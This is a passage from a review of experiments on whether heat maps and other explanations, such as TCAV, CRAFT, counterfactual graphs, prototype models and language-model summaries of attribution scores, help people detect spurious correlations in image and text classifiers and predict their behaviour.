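A network that relies on a spurious signal can give right answers for a bad reason, so checking its answers one by one may not expose it. Imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. It relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, and nobody has told her. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help her find out. (The same Adebayo led the 2018 study that scrambled networks' weights.)

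They planted one of three signals in a single class of the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network had come to rely on the signal, they took images that it had not assigned to the chosen class $j$, added the signal, and counted how many it now assigned to $j$:

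$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big(\text{label is } j \text{ with the signal} \,\big|\, \text{label is not } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

Adebayo and colleagues then computed three measures, each scoring how visually similar two heat maps are. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

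- **Known signal:** how closely the faulty network's map of an image with the signal matches an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how closely the faulty network's map of a clean image matches a sound network's map of it. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** how closely the two networks' maps match for an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the sound network would look faulty too.

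These are the results for hand X-rays, where the networks had to estimate the stage of bone development:

| Method | Known signal (tag) | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Known signal (blur) | Cause for concern (blur) | False alarm (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
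| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture, and did similarly with the stripes, but none did well with the blur. Given the false-alarm scores, an engineer who sees a highlighted tag can't be sure the network uses it. In a further comparison, maps from the network without the fault were scored on how well they matched the ideal map for the faulty network, and the scores fell between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting the tag but also the most prone to false alarms, which is consistent with the fact that it tends to draw outlines regardless of what the network has learned.

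Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of clean images give no reliable warning of a fault. Their results for three of the four methods are less discouraging than that. These methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which by the paper's own rule means that the faulty and sound networks' maps were only weakly similar. But the engineer can't use this difference to detect a fault, because she doesn't have a sound network to compare hers with.

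They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell beforehand about the possible spurious signals.

Without an explanation, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3 in both groups, but the difference was statistically significant only among people who had not been told about the spurious signals. The median was low enough to count as a rejection, at 2, only among people who knew about the signals and used TCAV, the concept-based method from the 2018 caption experiment. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, so it can find a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

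Adebayo and colleagues treat a 3, the middle of the scale, as a failure. That seems right for a hospital, which would not want reviewers to be undecided about a classifier that relies on tags instead of bones. Still, the maps did make people somewhat less keen on a bad classifier.

### What a machine can see in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three measures are hard to interpret. On a simple task with a planted stripe, they computed the known-signal measure for artificial maps. Perfect maps scored 1.000, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. A score of 0.65 is hard to judge without knowing what a useless map would score.

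The researchers propose replacing the person with a second network, a detector, which classifies each heat map as coming from a faulty or a sound network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the detector on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

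With Integrated Gradients maps, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes, depending on the signal, and at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, it worked even with clean images from classes unrelated to the planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

In their subtitle, Cardozo and colleagues say that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations, a deliberate reply to Adebayo and colleagues. The two results are compatible. The detector was trained on labelled maps from 140 networks, half of which had exactly the fault it was meant to find, whereas the engineer has one network and no labels. The fault was "unknown" only in the sense that nobody had described it to the detector in words. Cardozo and colleagues show that the maps contain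 information about the fault, and they agree that people often can't perceive it. A company could use such a detector to screen new networks for a fault it already worries about, but this would be a test for engineers rather than an explanation for users.

### Maps that contain the answer

If real maps are too subtle for people, simpler ones might work better. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) used simple rules to draw synthetic "oracle" maps that pointed to the right answer, and gave these to people. All 43 participants had some experience of machine learning.

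In one task, participants had to decide which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from mislabelled data and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. The oracle maps highlighted a vehicle or some rectangular shape when a network reported a bus or train, and some other object when it didn't. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. Some saw maps only while learning, and others also saw them during the test.

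| Maps shown | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, learning only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, learning only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, learning only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, learning and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, learning and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, learning and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about six people in each group, the averages are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. It does show that people can miss the answer even when the map contains it. Nobody told the participants the rules behind the oracle maps, and their interpretations varied widely, with one participant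 thinking a network looked for "long horizontal smears".

Im and colleagues report that maps helped people describe the networks more accurately, but only part of the data supports this. When participants described how the two networks differed, 5 of the 12 with oracle maps mentioned the mistakes about cars, compared with 1 of the 6 without maps and 3 of the 24 with real ones. In the blurring task, it was useful to notice that blurring never changed the answer when the network had found no bus or train. Five of the 6 people without maps noticed this, compared with 4 of the 12 with oracle maps and 3 of the 24 with real ones. The maps may have drawn people's attention away from this simple pattern and towards details of single images.

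### Which tasks benefit

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how heat maps affect what people do with images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 26 (55.3%) showed some benefit, 33 (70.2%) some null effect and 14 (29.8%) some harm.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. In one medical study, for example, heat maps helped doctors when the patient had the disease but led them to find disease in normal images. A study can also find that accuracy didn't change but people took longer. Müller warns against reading much into the totals, since a benefit in a single condition counts as much as a benefit in all of them. Only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, which is another reason for caution.

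Among the tasks studied, maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or a bug in the network. Developers said in interviews that maps helped them notice when a network focused on the wrong thing and think of ways to test it. In experiments, people with maps were more likely to report that a network relied on an artefact, and less likely to recommend a biased one. Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf task, where Grad-CAM produced a 20-point gain, also involved finding a bias.

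Müller's explanation is that a heat map shows people which part of an image the network relied on, which is most of what they need to know to spot this kind of fault. If the map highlights the snow around a wolf, anyone can see that the snow is not part of the animal. According to the review, maps did not help people recognise faults that have no location in the image, such as wrong training labels or re-initialised weights. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and go by the network's answers.

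Müller counts the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues among the successes because people with maps were less willing to recommend the faulty classifier, but notes that Adebayo and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. The experiments support the claim that maps help people detect bias only in the sense that people become more suspicious. People still can't be trusted to reject a faulty network, especially when the signal is something like a blur.

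Heat maps rarely helped people classify images themselves. People can already see what the picture shows when the task is easy. The studies that did find a benefit in easy tasks had compared people with random guessing or with randomly chosen image regions, which are very weak comparisons. In hard tasks, such as judging ages or dog breeds, people usually know where to look but not how to interpret what they see. Even doctors usually did not become more accurate with medical images when they had the maps, and the maps did not help experts find mines in sonar images.

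Heat maps did help in some experiments where people needed to know where to look. People learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test if heat maps had shown them which details to study. Their task resembles the leaf task of Colin and colleagues. Experienced chess players chose better moves with one kind of map, but worse moves with two other kinds, which highlighted too few or too many positions.

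Maps tended to help people judge the network more on images it got wrong, because they showed that it could fail on a picture that looked easy. But when people had to judge the image itself, maps helped only if the network was right. A person using a medical system is usually judging the image, so the map is least likely to help when the system has made a mistake.

Older research on visual search shows that accurate highlights help people find things in images, which gives some reason to think that software that points at a lesion could help the radiologists who want it. Müller could not say whether heat maps have the same effect, because the relevant medical studies compared doctors who had both the AI and the map with doctors who had neither. Müller's review also covers few expert users, and most of its studies used convolutional networks, so it provides little evidence about newer designs.

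Müller's review found, surprisingly, that the quality of the maps had little effect on performance, as in the age-guessing experiment. Baer and colleagues' 2026 experiment with jagged lines, which came after the review's literature search ended in February 2024, found a large effect. The results probably differ because people can guess an age without looking at the map, while the lines were hard to read without one. Müller expected quality to matter in such cases, and cites a study of visual quality control in which misplaced highlights made people do worse than with no explanation.

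## How people misread heat maps

A correct heat map can still give its reader a false belief about the network. To study misreading separately from bad maps, some researchers have removed the network from the experiment and coloured the input at random. If people still read more into the colours than is there, the cause must be the display or the people themselves.

### Long words and their neighbours

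In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each from English reviews. Every word had a red background of random strength, and a deeper red supposedly meant the word had more influence on an AI that judged the review's sentiment. For each sentence, the workers rated one word's importance to the AI from 1 to 7. The colour already indicated that importance, so two words in the same red should have got the same rating.

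Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but other things mattered too. Ratings rose with a word's length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and the same shade of red got a lower rating when the other words in the sentence were darker. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones, which suggests that people were partly rating how much the word would matter to them. One worker gave a full stop only a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

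The word-length effect reappeared among 25 German speakers and among 60 people who saw real Integrated Gradients scores, but the effect of positive and negative words did not with the real scores.

Schuff and colleagues suspected that long words seem important because their coloured area is larger, so they also showed the scores as a bar chart, separate from the text. This almost eliminated the word-length effect. They also used the first study's data to adjust the colours, strengthening the red of words that people would probably underrate and weakening it for the others. This stopped ratings from drifting upwards, but it distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other effects remained with both changes. Even with bars, which have a fixed top and bottom, people judged each word relative to the rest of its sentence.

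Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. They tested whether "York" seems more important when the "New" before it is darker. When the colours were assigned at random, it did if "York" itself was moderately coloured. An unrelated dark neighbour made a word seem less important, much as a grey patch looks paler beside a black one.

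This evidence is weaker than the evidence on word length. Two of the three significant neighbour effects only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049), and with real SHAP scores the effect within a phrase came from the word on the right instead of the left. Jacovi and colleagues tested no remedy, but they question whether software should score single words at all. Giving "New York" one score would at least spare readers from combining two scores.

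### Readers who supply their own reasons

The argument "all birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is logically valid. People call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because its conclusion is hard to believe. Psychologists call this belief bias. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) argues that belief bias can distort tests of explanations, since people can predict a good model's answers by working out the right answers themselves.

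Researchers gave 123 online workers questions about short Wikipedia passages and asked them to mark the words that a model would choose as its answer. One model was fairly good at the task. The researchers had trained another to follow a silly rule: find the last word of the question in the passage and answer with its first occurrence. Some passages also contained distractor sentences, which tend to fool models but not people. Workers saw either no highlights or the ten words with the highest gradient or Integrated Gradients scores. After each question, they saw the model's actual answer.

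| Model | No highlights | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, with distractors | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Silly rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Silly rule, with distractors | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Without highlights, workers predicted only 16% of the silly model's answers on ordinary passages. 48% of the time, they instead predicted the correct answer to the question, even though the feedback kept showing them that the model was doing something else. With plain-gradient highlights, that fell to 6%, so the highlights had largely stopped them from relying on their own beliefs about the answer.

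The better method also depended on the model. Integrated Gradients did better with the good model and the plain gradient did better with the silly one, so testing only the good model would have given a misleading ranking. When distractors fooled the good model, the plain gradient's gain over no highlights was not statistically significant, and workers gave the correct answer more often than the model's answer (60% against 49%).

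These numbers overstate how much people understood, because the highlights stayed on the screen during the predictions and could mark the answer. Workers who saw either kind of highlight became more accurate with practice, at around 15 questions, but workers who saw no highlights did not. The table leaves out each worker's first 15 questions, so it reflects practice that someone who receives one explanation of one loan decision doesn't get.

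In a second experiment, 48 workers looked at highlights from two models and chose the one likely to perform better. They could easily tell the good model from the silly one, choosing correctly 89% of the time with the plain gradient and 95% with Integrated Gradients. When the alternative was a more ordinary model that scored about 20 points below the good one, accuracy was still 85% with the plain gradient but fell to 52% with Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing. Half of the comments on the Integrated Gradients highlights complained of irrelevant words, but González and colleagues note that the models may still have used those words.

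Their suggestions for future experiments include using fictional subjects, about which nobody has prior beliefs. The jagged lines that Baer and colleagues used in 2026 are close to such subjects. Many of their participants stayed near chance even with perfect maps, so belief bias can't be the only obstacle.

### Outlines, masks and cut-offs

Software also has to turn the scores into a picture, which it can do in many ways. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps fitted the object in a photograph. A third saw ordinary heat maps, a third saw contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third saw masks that showed only the pixels above a cut-off. Each person judged 60 maps. They saw nine versions of each map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and picked all the versions that captured the object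 well.

People accepted an average of 3.6 versions of maps that covered too much, but only 2.4 of maps that covered too little. When maps covered too much, people accepted an average of 4.2 versions drawn as contours, 3.9 drawn as heat maps and 2.6 drawn as masks. Zhao and colleagues think people discounted the weaker areas around the object, which look the same as the strongest areas in a mask.

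The preferred cut-off also depended on the map. People preferred high cut-offs, which shrink the visible area, when the map extended beyond the object, and low ones when it missed part of the object. A designer can therefore make a map seem to fit better by adjusting the cut-off, without changing any of the scores.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) found a similar tolerance when 200 online workers rated maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The workers were less critical of maps that highlighted background than of maps that missed parts of the animal. They preferred Grad-CAM's smooth blobs to LIME's blocky patches, even after the researchers controlled for how well each map matched the areas other people had marked as important. Every Grad-CAM map scored at least 3, including some that marked only one of several animals.

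Tolerating highlighted background is harmless if the map only has to point to the animal. It is a problem for anyone checking for spurious signals, because the highlighted background may be the only visible sign that a network relies on snow. People can notice this when the task directs them to it, as the husky and wolf experiment showed, but they may overlook it when asked whether a map looks good.

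### Confidence and empty explanations

Changing the colour scale seems to do little to improve accuracy. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 online workers used LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME maps in three colour scales to judge whether a network had labelled images correctly. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, and no scale made a significant difference. The 78 participants with impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, reported less confidence and more effort than the others. This gap was wider with Cividis, a scale designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scale.

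The workers' average confidence was 73%. Some may have meant only that they were "fairly sure", not that they had a 73% chance of being right, but they were clearly overconfident. About 87% of them claimed at least some experience with explainable AI, so the overconfidence was not limited to beginners. Participants in Baer and colleagues' study also overrated their understanding when their maps were poor.

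Even an explanation with no useful content may make people more trusting. Social psychologists had found that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a justification, even an uninformative one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, 2019) tested whether uninformative explanations also increase trust in software. Thirty people, split into three groups, used a nutrition recommender with real explanations, placebo explanations or none. Trust was similar with placebo and real explanations, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a substantial difference.

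A placebo explanation is a useful control because it can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes a large decision-making experiment that included one. Real attributions were only marginally useful and sometimes led to worse decisions.

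Bad explanations don't always increase trust. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations, designed to be plausible but unfaithful, than when it gave none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image classification experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. That is also a misreading, since a network can be accurate for reasons that look strange to people. An explanation's effect on trust may depend on whether people notice anything odd about it and how strong their own opinions are.

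### A model of how people use scores

When Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested people on tables of data in 2026, they also tried to work out how participants had reasoned. Participants' accuracy depended on whether they had seen only the scores supporting the model's prediction or the opposing ones too, and on whether the scores were still on the screen:

| Scores shown | Income | Forest type | Wine |
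|---|---|---|---|
| None at any time | 68% | 58% | 61% |
| Supporting scores, on screen | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Supporting scores, in training only | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Scores for and against, on screen | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Scores for and against, in training only | 80% | 57% | 67% |

Adding the opposing scores raised accuracy by 6 points for income (not significant), 33 for forest type and 18 for wine. Few changes to a display have had effects this large, though part of the gain comes from people being able to add up the bars. The evidence that people kept what they had learned is weaker than the overall trend suggests. Of the six comparisons between people who had trained with scores and people who never saw any, only the one for supporting scores on wine was statistically significant.

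CoAX, the computer model that gives the paper its title, simulates people who predict a new case by remembering similar ones. Each remembered case gets a weight of

$$e^{-\alpha d}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where $d$ is how much it differs from the new case, $t$ is the time since the person saw it, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the person distinguishes between cases. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and a case that has faded too far drops out completely. The simulated person then favours the label with the larger total weight.

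The researchers built four strategies on this basis, taken from what students had said while thinking aloud. They then found the strategy that best fitted each person's answers:

- **Adding up the scores.** This was the best fit for everyone with scores for and against on the screen, apart from those who seemed to be guessing. With only supporting scores, it fitted 37–39% of sessions, and people had to guess from memory which label each score favoured.
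- **Comparing the highlighted features.** In 18–37% of sessions with supporting scores, people looked at the features with the highest scores and recalled cases with similar values.
- **Ignoring the scores.** In another 22–35%, people relied on a few favourite features, just as people without scores did.
- **Reading the scores as data.** In 3–7%, people looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the features' values, as one of the students had done with the wines.

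Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants overall. Once the scores for and against were off the screen, only 32–65% of people kept adding up the scores they remembered. The rest went back to relying on a few favourite features.

The simulated groups' accuracy closely matched the real groups', with a correlation of 0.988, but the researchers had fitted the simulation to the same people, which makes the match less impressive. For participants with scores for and against, a small neural network also did better than CoAX on one of the two measures of fit, the one that penalises extra parameters.

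Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used CoAX to simulate experiments they had not run. More training examples improved predictions made without scores, up to a point, but made little difference to predictions made with scores for and against. Adding features to the wine data made predictions harder without scores and easier with scores for and against. The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test on real people. They have not extended CoAX to photographs, where a person has to decide what a bright patch depicts before they can remember a feature or add a score.

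## Experiments comparing heat maps with other explanations

When people fail to predict or check a network's output using a heat map, the map may be unhelpful, or the task may be too hard with any explanation. Researchers can tell which by giving other people a different explanation for the same task. If the second group does well, the heat map was the problem.

### Testing for a named concept

Concept-based explanations try to name what a network detected, which a heat map does not do. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which tests whether a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example photographs.

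To find out whether stripes matter to the "zebra" logit, the user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs. In one test, 30 photographs of each concept were enough. The software runs both sets through the network and records the outputs of the units in one layer, called activations. It then fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept vector $v$. Finally, the software computes a gradient with respect to the activations $a$ instead of the pixels:

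$$s(x) = \nabla_a S_{\text{zebra}}(x) \cdot v$$

If $s(x)$ is positive, shifting the activations very slightly towards "striped" raises the logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $s(x)$ is positive, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9.

Even a set of unrelated photographs produces a vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This check removed "dotted" as an apparent influence on "zebra" in one layer. The score still doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the logit, because a concept that raises it slightly in every photograph scores 1, the same as one that raises it a lot.

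When an explanation names a concept, an expert can disagree with how the model uses it. The researchers tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease and often graded mild cases one level too high. The scores showed that aneurysms typical of the higher level also counted towards the mild level. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for the mild level.

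There is less evidence from lay people. In the caption experiment, workers with heat maps did hardly better than guessing, while TCAV scores closely matched what each network relied on. But the workers never saw those scores, so nobody knows whether they would have understood them. Participants in the 2022 study of dog-breed classifiers did see TCAV results, but they rejected the faulty classifier only after a warning about spurious signals.

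### Concepts that nobody has to think of first

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, removed the need to guess the right concept. Their software takes the photographs that a network gave one label, cuts them into many crops and records the activations for each crop as a row of a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $A$:

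$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. The software estimates a concept's importance from how much the network's output changes when the amount of that concept changes. It also draws a separate Grad-CAM map for each concept. Users look at the crops that contain the most of a concept and work out for themselves what those crops share.

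In an example from the CRAFT paper, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and an ordinary heat map didn't show why. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which looked like dirt and the ski trousers people wear to shovel snow. This explains the mistake much better, although the researchers named the concepts themselves and could have misread the image crops.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested CRAFT on the husky, leaf and fox tasks that Colin and colleagues had used for heat maps. They report a significant improvement on two of the three. This is the most relevant evidence for concept-based explanations, because participants had to predict the network's output for new images. It also suggests that the heat maps caused some of the earlier failures.

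*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also automated the naming of concepts. A language model generates attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a second model finds them in photographs. The concept vector is the average activation for image segments with the attribute minus the average for segments without it. The map shows where each named concept appears, weighted by how much the class's probability falls when the software blanks out that concept.

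In a test of the concept-based method ConEx, 58 people looked at a highlighted concept in a photograph and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% with two older concept methods. Guessing would give 20%. This shows that people could recognise the concepts, but not that they could predict what the network would do. The test had no group that saw ordinary heat maps.

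ConEx also keeps only concepts that appear in at least 15% of a class's photographs and that together overlap sufficiently with the object. Elisha and colleagues hope this will reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. That could be a drawback for an engineer looking for such correlations, because the filter would tend to discard the snow behind a junco even if the network relied on it.

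*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) splits a photograph into nested shapes, gives each a simple name based on its size and geometry, such as "small circle" or "large elongated shape", and assigns it a Shapley value. In a study with 43 people, participants saw only the parts of a photograph that an explanation had selected and guessed the object. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP. But when asked which explanation was easiest to interpret, they chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. The guessing task measures whether people can recognise the object in the picture, not whether they can predict the network's label, although the paper calls it forward simulation.

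### What would change the answer

To find a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the input $x'$ that is closest to the original $x$ but gets a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{label}(x') \neq \text{label}(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the change. For the imaginary network that compares crowns and cheeks, the search would return the same junco with its cheek whitened just enough to change the label.

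The method suits loan applications better than photographs. The closest image with a different label may look identical to the original, because networks can fail on changes that people can't see. Software for images therefore has to use only visible changes, such as covering part of the picture.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) built a display from many such changes. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence when everything else was hidden. About 80% of photographs had such a set with ten patches or fewer. Many had more than one such set, with an average of about two that shared no patches. The junco's head and tail would be an example, and a single heat map cannot show that either is enough. Their Structured Attention Graph starts from three different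 sufficient sets, removes one patch at a time and shows the network's confidence after each removal.

Sixty engineering students, split into three groups, then answered ten questions each. They saw two partly hidden versions of a photograph each time and judged which one the network would more confidently give the original label. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 right answers, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM and 5.4 for those with a second heat-map method. Guessing would average 5. Graph users took longer, but they were less confident when they were wrong, whereas heat-map users were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

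Few comparisons in this field have produced a gap this large, but the questions closely matched what the graph displayed. The graph shows what happens when patches are removed, and students could click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. When Shitole and colleagues removed this feature for another group, scores fell significantly but stayed above those for heat maps. The students were also making predictions about altered versions of a photograph whose explanation they had already seen. The experiment does not show that they could have predicted the label of a new bird, or that a rejected borrower could understand a bank's model from one counterfactual.

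### Models built to be understood

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested three image models of the readable kind that Rudin recommends on people, along with Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network. (Sunnie Kim led this study, and Been Kim led the work on TCAV.)

BagNet scores small regions of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so the heat map of those scores is part of the calculation. ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped invent, learns ten prototypes, or small patches of training photographs, for each bird species. It then adds up how closely parts of the new photograph resemble them. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks for one at each step.

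The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, 950 in all. In the first task, people saw ten photographs, each with an explanation of the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. Half the predictions were wrong. The researchers hid the species names so that participants would have to use the explanations rather than their own knowledge of birds. In the second task, people saw explanations for four possible species at once and chose the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

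| Explanation (bird photographs) | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right choice from four, network right | Right choice from four, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. The results were similar for everyday objects, where people accepted 55.2% of wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 64.4% with BagNet.

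ProtoPNet appears to protect users best against mistakes, but much of this advantage may come from its prototypes, which are taken from photographs of the predicted species. Its users could compare two birds, while Grad-CAM users had only a coloured patch and no species name. The supplementary material for *HIVE* describes a fairer version, in which Grad-CAM and BagNet users also saw three photographs of the predicted species. Grad-CAM users then accepted 83.2% of right predictions and 63.2% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points, which is about the same as ProtoPNet's. For BagNet, the gap was 28 points. Showing similar training images had also helped people in the 2021 ImageNet experiment, though not with dog breeds.

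Grad-CAM's 71.2% in the second task needs similar care. The researchers scaled the colours of the four maps together, so a species with stronger evidence had a brighter map. Choosing the brightest map would often give the species the network predicted, which is the right answer only when the network is right. When it was wrong, Grad-CAM users did no better than guessing. BagNet's results are odder. It always predicts the class with the strongest map, yet when Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people which species the model had chosen, they picked it only 50.4% of the time even when the model was right.

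Readable models also have a problem that heat maps don't, because they depend on the model's measure of similarity matching the person's. Participants' similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's (0.06). The tree structure was probably not the obstacle, since participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree about fruit.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE did not show these models as they work. It hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores, grouped the prototypes by species, and marked prototypes with rectangles, which can cover part of a bird when the model responded to the background. These are fair criticisms of HIVE as a test of the models. But the full explanations would have been hard to show to anyone, since ProtoTree has 511 decision points and people in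 pilot studies found even a single path of up to ten steps overwhelming.

The participants still wanted explanations. They would switch to a model without them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning their results, and one was surprised that "my score was not very much higher than random guessing".

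HIVE suggests that the task partly explains the poor results. A person who doesn't know birds has to decide whether the network has identified one correctly, using only an account of how the network reached its answer, and even a perfect account might not be enough to tell.

### Putting the scores into words

Another approach keeps the attribution scores and has a language model describe them. A 2026 tool by Eidt and Feldhus gives the model a picture of a heat map and a list of the strongest scores, and the model writes a short account in plain English or German. The same model then splits its account into separate claims. Ordinary code checks the numerical claims against the scores, and the model judges whether less precise claims are plausible. This process verified 181 of 204 claims about attributions (89%).

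The checks cover less than that figure suggests. According to the account for the prompt about the capital of France, the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured that the model answered "Paris". The software marked this claim as verified because the average score for "of" was 0.15, above the cut-off of 0.08. But the language model had added the part about connecting the words, which the score doesn't measure.

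The same thing could easily happen with photographs. Given a map with a bright patch on a junco's head, a language model might write that the network recognised the dark hood, based on what it has learned about juncos. This would be a guess, because the map doesn't show which feature of the head mattered. An explanation can agree with every score and still describe reasoning that never took place, and a fluent sentence gives lay users less reason for doubt than a puzzling patch of colour.

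Eidt and Feldhus credit the text with helping beginners. In their study, 18 computer science students answered comprehension questions about the displays, and novices averaged 95%, compared with 100% for the most experienced. Because there was no group without the text, the novices' high scores may be due to the text or to easy questions. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room for differences between novices and more experienced students.

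Explanations written from a fixed template, not by a language model, avoid invented reasons. MorphoSHAP uses a template to turn its Shapley values into sentences such as "the prediction is mainly supported by" a large elongated shape and a small circle. These sentences add nothing to the scores, so they are as faithful as the scores, but readers must still work out whether the elongated shape is a tail or a twig. Neither of the two tests with people measured whether the sentences helped.

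### Letting users group the words

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group words into phrases that each receive one score. Single words often mean little, and a phrase such as "made it worth it" loses its meaning when a heat map colours each word separately. The software deletes different combinations of phrases, collects ten answers from the language model to each altered prompt and estimates a Shapley value for every phrase. This needs no gradients, so it works with commercial models.

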